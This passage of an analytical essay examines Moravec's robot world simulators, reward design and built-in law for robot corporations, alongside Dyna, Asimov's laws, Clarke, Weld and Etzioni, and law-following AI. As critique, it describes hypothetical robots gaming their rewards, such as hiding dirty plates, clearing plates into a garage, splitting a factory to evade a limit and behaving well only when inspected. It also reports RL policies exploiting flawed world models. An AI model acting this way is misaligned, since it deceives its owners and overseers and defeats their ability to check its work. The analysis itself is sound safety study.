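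This world simulator would let a robot look ahead, practise, review its past work, explain what it was doing and predict what people want. The robot would not necessarily act on those predictions, but Moravec conflates predicting and acting in one of his examples.

### From a map to a working model

A first-generation robot's map records which parts of a room are solid. To simulate the room, the robot must also identify each solid thing and predict what it will do. In 1993 Moravec divided this work between two kinds of learned program. Perception primitives each recognize one kind of object, such as a glass or a drawer. Interaction primitives, which the factories had already collected, predict how the object will behave. Once the robot has recognized everything around it and attached the right predictions, its map becomes a model that it can run forward in time.

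Suppose there is a glass near the edge of the counter. The map shows it only as a small solid cylinder, but the working model can also predict that a nudge would knock it to the floor and break it. If the robot mistakes the glass for a plastic tumbler, the simulation will wrongly show it bouncing unharmed.

Much of the information the simulator needs can't be seen. In 1991 Moravec gave as examples the probable contents of kitchen counters and the force it takes to turn a tap, and he expected the work to take a large community of patient researchers. By 1999 he wanted thousands of programmers, along with robots that gathered experience. The simulator would now model cultural facts, such as an object's value and proper place, and psychological ones, such as the goals, beliefs, feelings and preferences of people and other robots, as well as the weight and texture of things.

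### Preview, rehearsal and imitation

The simplest use of the simulator is to run it slightly faster than real time. At one and a half times real speed, one second of computing covers the next second and a half, which leaves the robot half a second to stop. A robot about to swing a pan into a glass could see the glass fall in the simulation and stop the swing. Moravec called this "a kind of consciousness".

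A robot can also mentally rehearse a whole job. Before it cooks Beef Stroganoff in a new kitchen, it simulates the job many times with its conditioning suite switched on. Whenever the simulated elbow hits the simulated cabinet, the robot lowers the same weights that a real collision would have lowered. A second-generation robot needed six real dinners to learn to favour its left hand, but simulating them might take six minutes and would not damage the cabinet. After a real job, the robot can replay it in its spare time and try variations.

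Rehearsal also removes the need for a patient trainer. Moravec's 1991 version includes a small program that measures how nearly a series of actions achieves the desired task, and gives the "good" and "bad" signals in simulation. An earlier example involved a task with 100,000 possible sequences of actions, far too many for an owner who praises only the finished job. At one rehearsal per second, a robot could try them all in about 28 hours. But somebody has to write the program, and its measure of success replaces the judgment of an owner who could object to something nobody had anticipated.

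A robot that can simulate people could also learn by imitation. It would watch someone do a task and work out a program for doing the same. This would partly make up for bad signals, because a person can show the robot how to scrub both sides of a plate, which no module in Moravec's example suite detects. But if the robot then practises with its conditioning suite switched on, and the suite rewards speed, it will gradually unlearn the scrubbing.

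### Sutton's Dyna

Reinforcement learning had a working form of rehearsal before Moravec published his version. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a class of designs in which a single learning process alternates between the world and a learned model of it.

One version, Dyna-Q, builds on Q-learning. After each real action, the agent corrects its estimates as usual and records in its model the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. Between real actions, it picks a remembered situation and action, looks up the predicted result in the model, and corrects its estimates as if the event had just occurred.

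In the earlier cooking example, the robot had to cook five dinners before credit for the 10-point result reached the chopping step. With Dyna-Q, it needs to cook only one. If it replays that dinner overnight, its value estimates approach 10 for serving, 9 for plating, 8.1 for simmering, 7.3 for browning and 6.6 for chopping.

Sutton tested Dyna on a navigation task. Around 1996, Weiser and Lima, in *An Integrated Learning, Planning and Reacting Algorithm*, applied it to a real wheeled robot that detected obstacles by sonar. Moravec's simulator, which had to model places like a kitchen with people in it, was far more ambitious than anything Dyna had learned. His robot would also use its simulator to check its next move before making it, whereas Dyna does no planning between perception and action, according to a 1991 summary, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*.

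The same summary describes Dyna's learned models as "ofttimes incorrect". These models predict rewards as well as events, and rehearsing with them brings the agent closer to the behaviour that earns the most reward. If the reward is a poor measure of what the owner wants, rehearsal does not correct it.

### The candles on the table

In 1999 Moravec imagined asking a third-generation robot why there are candles on the table. The robot consults its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, and replies that it set them out because its owner enjoys dining by candlelight and it likes to please its owner. In 2000 he added that the robot would reply "honestly". He kept the example in an encyclopaedia article, *robotics* (2003), where he moved the date for the third generation to 2040.

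The robot can store facts about others in its simulator, such as the owner's taste for candlelight or the cat's hatred of the vacuum cleaner. In Moravec's design, the robot's own likes, such as liking to please the owner, come from its conditioning suite.

Two robots might have identical simulators but different reward modules. One has a module that rewards it for hearing the word "good". It simulates the dinner, predicts that candles will earn praise, and sets them out. The other has modules that reward only speed and charged batteries. It predicts the owner's pleasure just as accurately, but it leaves the candles in the drawer because fetching them would take two minutes and the owner's pleasure has no effect on its score.

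Moravec made this distinction himself when he described robot corporations in 1993. He wrote that powerful reasoning and simulation modules would plan, while "much simpler" conditioning modules would define how desirable each outcome was. He expected fourth-generation robots to have a similar structure. Yet he never said which module would make the robot with the candles like pleasing its owner. The closest one he described gives a reward when it hears the word "good", rather than when the owner is pleased.

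Moravec told Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, that when a robot says "I don't like to bump into things", it means that it gets a negative signal whenever it collides with something or imagines a collision. By the same rule, "I like to please my owner" means that the robot gets a positive signal whenever it pleases its owner or imagines doing so. Some module must therefore detect when the owner is pleased. Since the suite can respond to imagined events, that module could read the simulator's model of the owner and issue a reward whenever the simulated owner is content.

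This is the most generous reading of the candle example, and it would be a real improvement on praise because it would cover tastes the owner never mentions. But the reward would then depend on an estimate of the owner's feelings, and the robot would favour anything whose appeal to the owner was overestimated. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the owner loves surprise parties, the robot will keep arranging them.

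The robot's honesty has a similar weakness, because its answer comes from its model of itself, which may be wrong. For a robot rewarded by praise, an accurate answer would be that candles tend to make the owner say "good". Moravec told Platt that a third-generation robot would have "nothing but your best interests at heart" because people would program it that way. He was right that the motive would have to come from the programming, but nobody had written such a program.

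### Foresight and a faulty signal

A simulator can help a robot prevent harm by improving its predictions. In the interview, Moravec described a robot that reasons that it must handle an object carefully because its owner values the object and would be angry if it broke. A second-generation robot would have to break a vase to learn that this angers its owner. With a simulator, a single module that punishes the robot for angering its owner can protect the vase, the good glasses and the unfinished jigsaw puzzle without anyone having to list them for the manufacturer.

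Foresight also helps with delayed complaints. In the dishwashing example, a robot that wiped only the fronts of the plates earned 62 points a load before complaints, against 45 for a proper wash. Suppose that "bad" now subtracts 100 points, and that the owner finds a greasy back in one load out of five. A robot with a simulator can predict the complaint, which takes an average of 20 points off each load. Wiping only the fronts then earns 42 points, so the robot washes the plates properly.

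The simulator also models the owner's habits, so the robot can use it to hide poor work. If the owner takes plates from the top of the stack, the robot can put the greasiest ones at the bottom, where the owner finds them half as often.

| Method | Before complaints | Expected complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper wash | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Wiping the fronts, plates in any order | 62 | −20 | 42 |
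| Wiping the fronts, greasiest plates at the bottom | 62 | −10 | 52 |

The robot with the best model of its owner leaves the plates dirty. Its predictions are all correct, but its signal is wrong because it punishes the robot for the owner's complaints, when the owner cares about grease.

Simulation also speeds up the search for such tricks. If one random variation in 5,000 earns more reward than honest work, a robot that tries a new variation on each night's dishes will need almost 14 years, on average, to find it. With 1,000 rehearsals a night, it will need five nights. The owner of a second-generation robot would see some clumsy early attempts and could say "bad", but a robot that rehearses in simulation has already formed the habit before its owner sees it. Moravec counted it as an advantage that such a robot would probably succeed at its first physical attempt, but this is an advantage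 only when the task is honest.

### Goals compiled into programs

Third-generation robots would still need outside programs for complicated jobs, and Moravec expected these programs to become too intricate for people to write. In 1993 he proposed that factory supercomputers write them using theorem provers, which are programs that search for logical proofs. He based the idea on STRIPS, the reasoning program for Shakey, a mobile robot that SRI developed in the late 1960s. STRIPS expressed the robot's situation and abilities as sentences of logic, then looked for a proof that some sequence of actions would reach the goal. The robot then carried out that sequence. Shakey's computer ran at about 0.1 MIPS (100,000 instructions per second), which limited the robot to steering around a few blocks.

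Suppose there are twelve dirty plates in the kitchen, and a robot can either wash a plate or carry a stack of plates to another room. Its owner gives it the goal "no dirty plate is in the kitchen". Washing the plates would take twelve actions, but carrying the stack to the garage would take only one. A prover that looks for the shortest solution will choose the garage, and its proof that this meets the goal will be correct.

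Moravec wrote that, given enough time and space, a theorem prover will find a correct solution "of whatever generality, subtlety and deviousness is required", provided it starts from a correct description of the present and desired states of the world. He meant this as praise, and deviousness is useful when a robot has to fit a bolt behind a motor. The danger lies in the condition, because a proof can use a gap in the description as freely as a choice that the owner deliberately left open.

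His example for the factories, assembling a robot from a design database, nearly meets the condition, since the database presumably lists every part. Fourth-generation robots would do the compiling themselves, from statements as general as "earn a living" or "make more robots". The second does not specify how many robots to make, which materials to use or when to stop. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) kept these goals but dropped the passage about the theorem prover and its deviousness.

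The design contains some protection. In 1993 Moravec expected third-generation robots to adapt their compiled programs to actual circumstances. If a fourth-generation robot adapted its programs this way with a conditioning suite switched on, a plan to dismantle the owner's car for parts would trigger the module that punishes breaking things. The robot would also understand language partly by simulation. When someone mentions that the bath is running, it extends its simulation to the tub, foresees an "undesirable" overflow and turns off the tap. It needs a module, in addition to the simulator, to treat the overflow as undesirable.

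Moravec had described the ideas needed for a better safeguard. He admired a geometry program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in 1959, which drew an example figure and measured it before trying to prove a claim, and gave up on the claim if the figure contradicted it. A robot could similarly test a compiled plan by running it in the simulator and dropping it if the simulated owner was horrified. Moravec suggested such tests for catching false inferences but did not extend them to unwanted plans. The safeguard would have caught the plates in the garage, but it would work less well against plans that the owner would never find out about.

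### Robots that practise in learned models

Robots now rehearse actions in simulation much as Moravec described, and within the decade he predicted. Their simulators are learned world models, which typically predict the next camera image, or a compressed version of it, from recent images and the robot's next action. Moravec's simulators were instead to be assembled from labelled objects with known behaviour.

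Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained three robots entirely inside such models. They recorded each robot moving about and handling things for 4 to 21 hours, and trained a world model on the recordings. They then used reinforcement learning inside the model to produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and ran it on the physical robot without further training. An arm pushed a T-shaped block into position in 9 of 10 trials, a four-legged robot pushed a cube into a soccer goal in 9 of 10, and a humanoid lifted a box by its handle in 8 of 10.

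Ten trials are few, and on the box a policy that imitated human demonstrations did nearly as well, with 7 successes. The main result is that rehearsal alone can produce a skill that works in the physical world. Rehearsal can also improve a skill the robot already has. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%.

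Some modern robot policies predict the near future while they act, much like Moravec's preview. *GlanceWAM* (2026) reports a robot that does this only occasionally, to save time. The robot succeeded in 79.2% of physical trials, compared with 69.6% for a leading policy, π0.5. The two systems also had different training, so the predictions may not account for the whole gap.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested how far ahead a robot can usefully plan with V-JEPA 2.1, a model that predicts compressed images, on tasks of 16 to 53 steps. With five-step predictions, the model could reliably distinguish an expert's actions from random ones only five to ten steps ahead. The robot rarely succeeded when it had to plan a whole task from its first view of the scene. Letting it look again after each step helped a little, and giving it intermediate goals helped most.

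Accurate predictions matter more in unfamiliar surroundings. *GreenWAM* (2026) compared a robot's predicted video with what happened next in a physics simulator, which stood in for reality. In randomized scenes, the robot succeeded 85% of the time when its predictions were most accurate and 27% when they were least accurate. Unfamiliar scenes may cause both bad predictions and bad grips, so these figures do not prove that bad predictions cause bad grips. Still, every owner's kitchen is unfamiliar at first, and Moravec expected rehearsal to help his robot most there.

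### Policies that exploit the model

Reinforcement learning trains a robot to do whatever earns the most reward, so if an error in its model of the world earns a lot, the robot will learn to exploit it. The humanoid in Amigo and colleagues' experiment exploited two such errors. In one, it moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, it kept its hand at a distance and drew the box towards itself with what the researchers call an "invisible force".

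Researchers call this model exploitation. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent that exploited flaws in its own learned model. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the phrase caught on after their paper and one by Michael Janner and colleagues in 2019, but the problem is older. Nick Jakobi and colleagues wrote in 1995 about the gap between simulated and physical robots, and Jeff Schneider wrote in 1996 about exploiting a model's uncertainty. So some roboticists knew of the problem while Moravec was still revising his forecasts.

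*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a precise definition. Write J for the total reward that a policy can expect. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J(A) > J(B) in the model, but J(B) > J(A) in reality.

If teleporting the box earns 9 points in the model and nothing in reality, while gripping the handle earns 7 in both, the model ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Reward hacking involves the same kind of reversal, but between the designer's reward and the true reward in a single world. The study proves that when a robot can adjust its behaviour in small steps in every direction, such reversals are unavoidable unless the model ranks every policy exactly as reality does or scores all policies equally.

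Some reversals are too small to matter, so the study also calculates how far ahead a robot can plan without risking a large one:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

H is the safe horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count in the robot's decisions. δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for any single step, and ε is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate if each step earns between 0 and 1 point. With ε at 1 and δ at 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. To extend it to 101, δ must fall to 0.0001, so planning about ten times further requires a model a hundred times as accurate. The formula covers the worst case, and many robots could plan further without trouble. It also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, an assumption that does not hold in a kitchen.

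A policy's exploitation of simulator errors matters for Moravec's factory screening as well as for rehearsal. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested whether world models could predict how often different robot policies succeed. A standard model predicted success in cases where the gripper had missed, so it overestimated the weakest policies most. Its estimated success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 for a better-trained model. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes training a policy inside a simulator and checking whether it finds loopholes as the strictest test of the simulator, because this can expose errors that a comparison with recorded data misses.

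Amigo and colleagues used that test to repair their model. They ran the exploiting policies on the real humanoid, where the box stayed on the table, and retrained the model on the recordings. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data and removed the exploits they had illustrated. They also had people explore the models through virtual reality headsets to find where the predictions went wrong. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) used a similar repair, named after Dyna, on models in which a cube "magically" stuck to a gripper that had missed it. On the harder version of a simulated task, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. According to the study, nobody can yet say when the exploits will come back.

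Other researchers try to prevent the damage during training. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores imagined events for signs of hallucination, so that the robot learns less from false ones. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a model that followed the robot's commands more faithfully raised final success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points on four real tasks, with 25 trials of each.

Moravec anticipated part of this. He warned in 1993 that the data behind a simulator might have "gaps or distortions", and in 1999 he wanted the simulation to keep adjusting its models to match actual events, which is essentially the repair that worked on the humanoid. He does not mention in his accounts that a robot learning from rewards will seek out the gaps, which makes a rare error matter much more than its rarity suggests.

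Tuning the world model also leaves the reward unchanged. Like Moravec, Amigo and colleagues kept the world model separate from the reward. Their world model predicted the next image, and for the cube task a reward model trained on frames that people had labelled scored the prediction. Frames of useful behaviour earned 1 point and frames with the cube in the goal earned 10. Under a standard learning algorithm with short practice episodes, the robot learned to collect single points by repeatedly approaching the cube and backing away. The researchers' own algorithm learned to score goals from the same reward, so the labels were good enough for a better algorithm. But more accurate predictions about the cube would not have stopped the robot from going back and forth, because it was in fact approaching the cube each time.

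## How were robot corporations to be kept within the law?

Moravec designed his most elaborate controls for companies rather than household robots. By about 2050, he thought, fully automated companies would make nearly everything people need and plan far better than any human board. Taxes, fines and customers would put pressure on these robot corporations from outside, as they do on companies today. Moravec also wanted to build the law into the companies' motives, so that they would comply even when nobody was checking.

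### Why people would depend on these companies

In 1993 Moravec expected robots to replace technicians, drivers and construction crews, and computers to take over policy making, law, engineering and research. Shareholders would still collect profits, because owners don't have to work. Moravec doubted that a jobless majority would put up with this for long. He expected them to vote to tax the companies to fund pensions, and to gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth" until most people lived on pensions.

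People would then depend on companies they no longer had a role in. If the companies stopped paying tax, there would be no employees to strike. Moravec therefore wrote that voters' main job would be to protect their retirement benefits.

Most of the outside controls Moravec listed already exist. The law lets companies own property and sign contracts but gives them no right to life, and a court can fine, restrict or dissolve a company even if no humans work there. A company also needs income. In Moravec's future, that income would come mostly from "choosy human customers", and a company's biggest expense would be tax, at a rate only humans would vote on. He had few qualms about denying the vote to superior machines, because engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving, much as evolution produced the worker castes of social insects.

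Two of Moravec's controls go further than anything governments do to companies now. The authorities could buy force from some companies to use against others, and they could control companies in advance through "intrusions directly into their software".

These controls have limits, some of which Moravec pointed out. Companies would operate worldwide while communities set taxes locally, so a community that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away. The companies' customers would also be the voters, and he expected companies to become very good at influencing them. Changing a company's software would help only if inspectors could tell which part to change in a program more intelligent than they are. Control would therefore depend heavily on the companies' own goals.

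### Law as a motive

A robot corporation, like a fourth-generation robot, would have one part that made plans and a simpler part, consisting of conditioning modules or a set of axioms, that determined which outcomes the company preferred. Moravec proposed that people require companies to build the law into this simpler part.

Moravec's model was the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under these, a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Moravec wanted a far longer set of laws, "perhaps the entire body of corporate law", with human rights and antitrust provisions and weightings to settle conflicts.

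Moravec wrote that companies built this way would have "no desire to cheat" and would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". But he added that they might sometimes find "creative interpretations of the laws", so the laws would need a period of tuning before they worked as intended. He repeated all of this in 1995.

The two parts of the design are hard to combine. A module that detects collisions can be very simple, but a simple module couldn't apply corporate law, which is full of terms such as "reasonable care" and "good faith" that courts can argue over for years. If the module relied on the planner's reading of the law, the planner would be interpreting the rules that restrain it. Moravec did not say which arrangement he had in mind.

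### A paint factory beside a river

To see what built-in law could achieve, suppose a robot corporation's paint factory produces 70 kilograms of waste solvent a day. The law allows a factory to release 10 kilograms a day into the river. Treating the rest costs $40,000 a day, while dumping it costs nothing.

Suppose first that the company cares only about money. The fine for a day's dumping is $200,000, but inspectors catch the dumping only one day in ten. The expected fine is therefore $20,000 a day, half the cost of treatment, so the company dumps the solvent and tries to keep the inspectors away.

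Now suppose the company has a conditioning module that counts each day over the limit as a loss of $60,000. The company knows what it has released, so it can't avoid this penalty by hiding the waste from inspectors. The built-in penalty is less than a third of the fine, but it works better and makes treatment the cheaper choice. This example is the strongest support for Moravec's claim that such companies would have no desire to cheat.

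The company gains nothing by deceiving itself if the module responds to the company's own best estimate of its releases. But if the module responds only to readings from a meter on the outlet pipe, the company would do better with a broken meter.

Even with a good meter, the company will break the law whenever obeying it costs more than the penalty. If the treatment plant breaks down and hauling the waste away costs $90,000 a day, the company will dump the solvent and accept the $60,000 loss. It has no sense of having cheated, because the law affects its motives only through the penalty. The built-in penalty is only a number in the company's planner, so unlike a real fine, it raises no money for cleaning the river.

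Moravec's remark about companies being happy to die suggests a much larger penalty, greater than the value of the whole company. If the penalty were $10 billion, the company would haul the waste away at almost any cost. It would also try to prevent accidents. If a worn valve had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking on any day, the expected penalty would be $10,000 a day, which is a good reason to replace the valve.

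An absolute prohibition is stricter and harder to follow. If the company may never take any risk of exceeding the limit, it can't open the factory, because any valve might leak, so somebody has to decide how small a risk is acceptable. Absolute rules can also conflict. Suppose the only way to stop a fire from spreading to nearby houses is to drain the solvent tank into the river. If the company has one absolute rule against pollution and another against letting people come to harm, it has no lawful option. Moravec had a good reason for wanting weighted rules, because they would let the company save the houses.

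But neither a large weight nor an absolute rule helps if the law's definitions are poor. The limit in this example applies to "a factory", so for $5,000 a day the company can divide its site into seven legally separate factories, each with its own pipe and allowance of 10 kilograms.

| Method | Daily cost with the fine | With a $60,000 built-in penalty | With a $10 billion built-in penalty | Solvent in the river |
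|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the waste | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 10 kg |
| Dumping it | $20,000 | $60,000 | $10 billion | 70 kg |
| Dividing the factory | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 70 kg |

Dividing the factory is the cheapest method in every column, and it puts as much solvent in the river as dumping does. The size of the penalty makes no difference because the company never breaks the rule as written. Moravec predicted this sort of creative interpretation, and a company with a superhuman planner would be exceptionally good at it.

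### What tuning assumes

Legislators would start tuning the law once somebody noticed the seven pipes. They could redefine a factory to include all neighbouring sites with the same owner. If the company then switched to a solvent that the law doesn't list, legislators would have to amend the list. Each correction would bring the written law closer to its purpose. The idea is reasonable, since human legislatures close tax loopholes in much the same way, but it relies on four assumptions.

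Tuning the law assumes that people notice the breaches. Suppose a company finds 20 loopholes. Fifteen cause visible damage within a year, such as killing fish, and five cause damage that takes decades to appear. The tuners close the fifteen. The company now has a spotless record, which makes the tuning look successful, but it still uses the other five. Moravec's word "period" also implies that tuning would end. Yet he expected competition to force companies to keep inventing products, and each one might do something that the people who wrote the law had never considered.

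Tuning also depends on mistakes being reversible. A company can pay overdue taxes with interest, but it can't easily remove solvent from groundwater. The tuners would have to catch the worst loopholes in a simulation or while the company was still small.

They would also need to be able to change the law once they found a problem. In the example, the new definition of a factory costs the company $35,000 a day, so the company has a motive to persuade legislators to keep the old one, and lobbying is legal. The power Moravec proposed to alter a company's software would deal with a company that refused the change, but it wouldn't help if the company had already talked the voters out of it.

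Finally, the company must behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Suppose inspectors sample the river on the first Monday of each month, and the module uses the same samples to check compliance. The company will treat its waste on those Mondays and dump it on other days. Every sample will be clean, so neither the module nor the tuners will detect a violation of the built-in law.

### Police clauses and Platt's objection

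Moravec expected some companies to go wrong despite their built-in laws. Accidents, unintended interactions or human malice might occasionally produce a rogue with "superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals". He proposed "police" clauses in the core laws, which would make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw. They could refuse to supply it or, if necessary, use force. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make overgrown companies split into competitors, so that no single company became too powerful for the rest. Other clauses would limit the powers that companies could sell to people, since a company forbidden to attack anyone might otherwise sell weapons to customers not bound by that law.

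These clauses would work best against a fault that affects one company at a time. If one paint company in ten begins poisoning its customers, the other nine can stop its pigment supply. But all ten carry the same corporate law. If that law defines a factory badly, all ten will divide their sites, and none will recognize the others as outlaws. Breaking up large firms creates more companies, but they all still carry the same law.

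The two kinds of clause could also conflict. If nine companies jointly refuse to supply a tenth, they might be policing a company that has broken the law or colluding against a successful competitor. Companies might therefore interpret the clauses so that collusion counts as policing.

In an interview published in *Wired* in October 1995, Platt asked Moravec whether robot corporations would exploit loopholes in their instructions, as businesses already do with federal regulations, and whether they would steal from each other and cheat on their taxes. Moravec replied that "some kind of malfunction" could always produce a rogue corporation, and described the police and antitrust clauses.

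A robot corporation that exploits a loophole is acting on its motives and laws together, not malfunctioning. Platt objected that the added clauses were just more rules, needed only because robots had broken the original ones, and that the whole system still looked unstable.

"It is unstable," Moravec agreed, but he said that everything would depend on how people created it. He called crafting these machines and their corporate laws "the most important thing humanity ever does" and expected the best minds of the twenty-first century to work on it. He described the remaining work as drafting and implementing good laws, but he didn't explain what would make a set of laws stable.

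### Clarke's study of Asimov's laws

While Moravec was proposing an elaborate version of Asimov's laws, others were examining the originals. Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems consultant, wanted to know whether rules like these could reliably control real machines. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for the magazine *IEEE Computer*, Clarke (1993) treated Asimov's stories as a long thought experiment about a design.

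Asimov's robot stories are biased evidence, since a robot that obeys its laws without incident makes a dull story. He said that the 61 words of the laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to supply him with plots. But the need for plots also makes the stories useful, because it kept an inventive writer searching the same short text for loopholes for nearly fifty years, much as a company with a strong planner would search the tax code.

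Many of the failures came from definitions. In one story, an engineer orders a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and the robot, which is much stronger than a person, bends the bar and ruins an experiment. In another, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as an injury, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. In a later novel, robots realize that the First Law protects only those their designers defined as human. A manufacturer could therefore exclude people by their accent or skin colour without changing the law.

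Clarke also described a murder carried out through two robots. A person tells one to add a chemical to a glass of milk and the other to serve the milk. The victim dies of poisoning, but each robot has obeyed the law as far as it knows. A robot corporation could divide its knowledge in the same way, with one subsidiary filling unlabelled tanks and another emptying them into the river. A built-in law applied to each subsidiary separately would not prevent this.

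Asimov's first story to state the laws, "Runaround", is about how they are weighed against each other. According to The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be*, two men send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, but a toxic gas nearby threatens to destroy it. Speedy retreats from the gas, turns back to obey the order as the danger recedes, and ends up going round in circles. Clarke's explanation is that the order was weak and Speedy's drive to protect itself was strong, so the two balanced at a certain distance.

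Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order pulls Speedy forward with a strength of 4, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 100 divided by its distance in metres. The two are equal at 25 metres. Speedy retreats if it gets closer than that and advances if it is farther away, so it stays 25 metres from the selenium without either fetching it or going home. The men free Speedy by putting their own lives at risk, which brings in the First Law and overrides both other drives. The weights cause the deadlock, and a strict ranking of the laws resolves it. The burning paint factory had the opposite problem, because two absolute rules conflicted and there were no weights to choose between them.

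Clarke tried to complete the laws by writing down the ones the stories took for granted. One is a meta-law that forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions. Another, the Procreation Law, forbids a robot to help design or build any robot that the laws don't govern. Moravec expected his fourth-generation robots to design their own successors, but the clauses he proposed for companies include no such rule. Clarke found that each addition made the laws more complicated and created new problems of interpretation. He also expected a political process for writing real laws to produce "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

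Changing the laws later would be difficult too. Clarke thought most of a machine's values would be implicit and scattered through its software, rather than stored in one place where people could replace them. Moravec's design does better because it keeps the motives in separate modules. The tuners would know where to make a change, but they might not be able to predict how it would interact with the other modules.

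Clarke concluded that it is "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with a set of rules. That is a strong conclusion to draw from fiction. Human laws don't reliably constrain people either, and societies still benefit from them. The stories do show that a short, sensible set of laws can fail in many ways even when every robot tries to obey it. A version containing all of corporate law would have thousands more definitions to get wrong. Clarke's article appeared more than a year before Moravec's 1995 version, which keeps the passage on corporate law but does not address these problems.

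### A program that avoids harm

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, at the University of Washington, tried to turn part of Asimov's First Law into working mathematics. They began with two examples of machines that follow orders. One repairs a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. The other, a program ordered to reduce the used space on a disk below 90%, deletes irreplaceable files to do so.

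These are misspecified goals, and the second has the same structure as the order to clear dirty plates from the kitchen. Weld and Etzioni were working on planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal, as Shakey's did. They added a kind of instruction called dont-disturb, which names a condition that the planner must never make false. For the disk, the condition is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. In symbols, a plan with n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if

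W₀ ⊨ Cθ implies Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ, for every j from 1 to n.

W₀ describes the world before the plan starts, and Wⱼ describes it after action j. C is the condition, θ fills in specifics, such as a file's name, and ⊨ means "guarantees". So if the condition holds for a given file at the start, it must still hold after every action.

Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb condition. Suppose it is considering deleting a file called paper.tex, which has no copy on tape. Deletion would make the condition false, so the planner has four possible responses:

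- It can ignore the threat if the harmful effect was already true at the start. This doesn't apply, because paper.tex still exists.
- It can prevent the effect if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances. This doesn't apply either, because deletion always removes the file.
- It can satisfy the condition in another way, by copying paper.tex to tape.
- It can reject the action and look for another way to free up space.

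The planner will therefore either back up the file or leave it alone. If it can free enough space only by destroying valuable files, it must refuse the order. A weaker instruction, restore, requires the planner to clean up when it has finished, for example by compressing any files it had to expand. Dont-disturb always overrides the user's orders, which always override restore.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the planner a numerical score for every state of the world, which would have been closer to Moravec's weights. They decided against it because the planner might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Their planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal and respects the conditions. This makes the search easier, but the planner can't weigh a small harm against a large benefit. They listed such trade-offs among the unsolved problems.

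Their method shows that engineers can build in an absolute prohibition and have a program enforce it, if they describe the harm correctly. The file condition has its own gap, because the program can free space by emptying paper.tex. The file still exists, so the condition remains true even though the user's work is gone.

The paint company could find a gap in the definition of dont-disturb, which only forbids new violations. Suppose the condition is that the river contains less than a certain concentration of solvent. If the river is already over that level when the company starts work, the condition is already false, and the rule doesn't stop the company from making the pollution worse. Weld and Etzioni chose this rule because it makes any set of dont-disturb conditions consistent, and they needed to be able to give a machine several prohibitions without first proving that it could obey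 them all.

The method also assumes that the planner has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable results. None of these assumptions holds for a company. For example, ten companies that share a river could each stay within their pollution limits while their combined pollution kills the fish.

Asimov's First Law also requires robots to prevent harm, but Weld and Etzioni only made suggestions about how to implement this part. A program could stop users from endangering their own files, as computers already do by requiring confirmation before deleting everything. Weld and Etzioni suspected that people would find more of this extremely annoying. A machine with a general duty to prevent harm might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing useful work.

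They presented the paper as a call to arms and predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that this prediction has not come true.

### Law-following AI

Moravec's proposal now has a close counterpart in legal scholarship. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. It focuses mainly on software that can do any job a person can do at a computer, especially in government.

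"Law-Following AI" contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when breaking it would do the user more harm than good. An effective henchman commits few obvious crimes, because the user might get caught. The paint company that compares a $20,000 expected fine with a $40,000 treatment bill reasons the same way.

O'Keefe and colleagues connect the henchman to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s "bad man" of 1897, who cares only about the material consequences of breaking the law. The alternative is a person who takes what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view" and accepts a rule as a standard for guiding and judging conduct, whatever the penalty.

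Moravec's claim that his companies would have no desire to cheat sounds like Hart's internal point of view, but a weighted module doesn't fully produce that view. A company with a built-in penalty of $60,000 is better than Holmes's bad man because it has no reason to fear inspectors, but it still breaks the law whenever the gain exceeds $60,000. To take the internal point of view, it would have to stop treating a breach as one more expense. It would also have to care about the purpose of the pollution limit, or it would still divide the factory.

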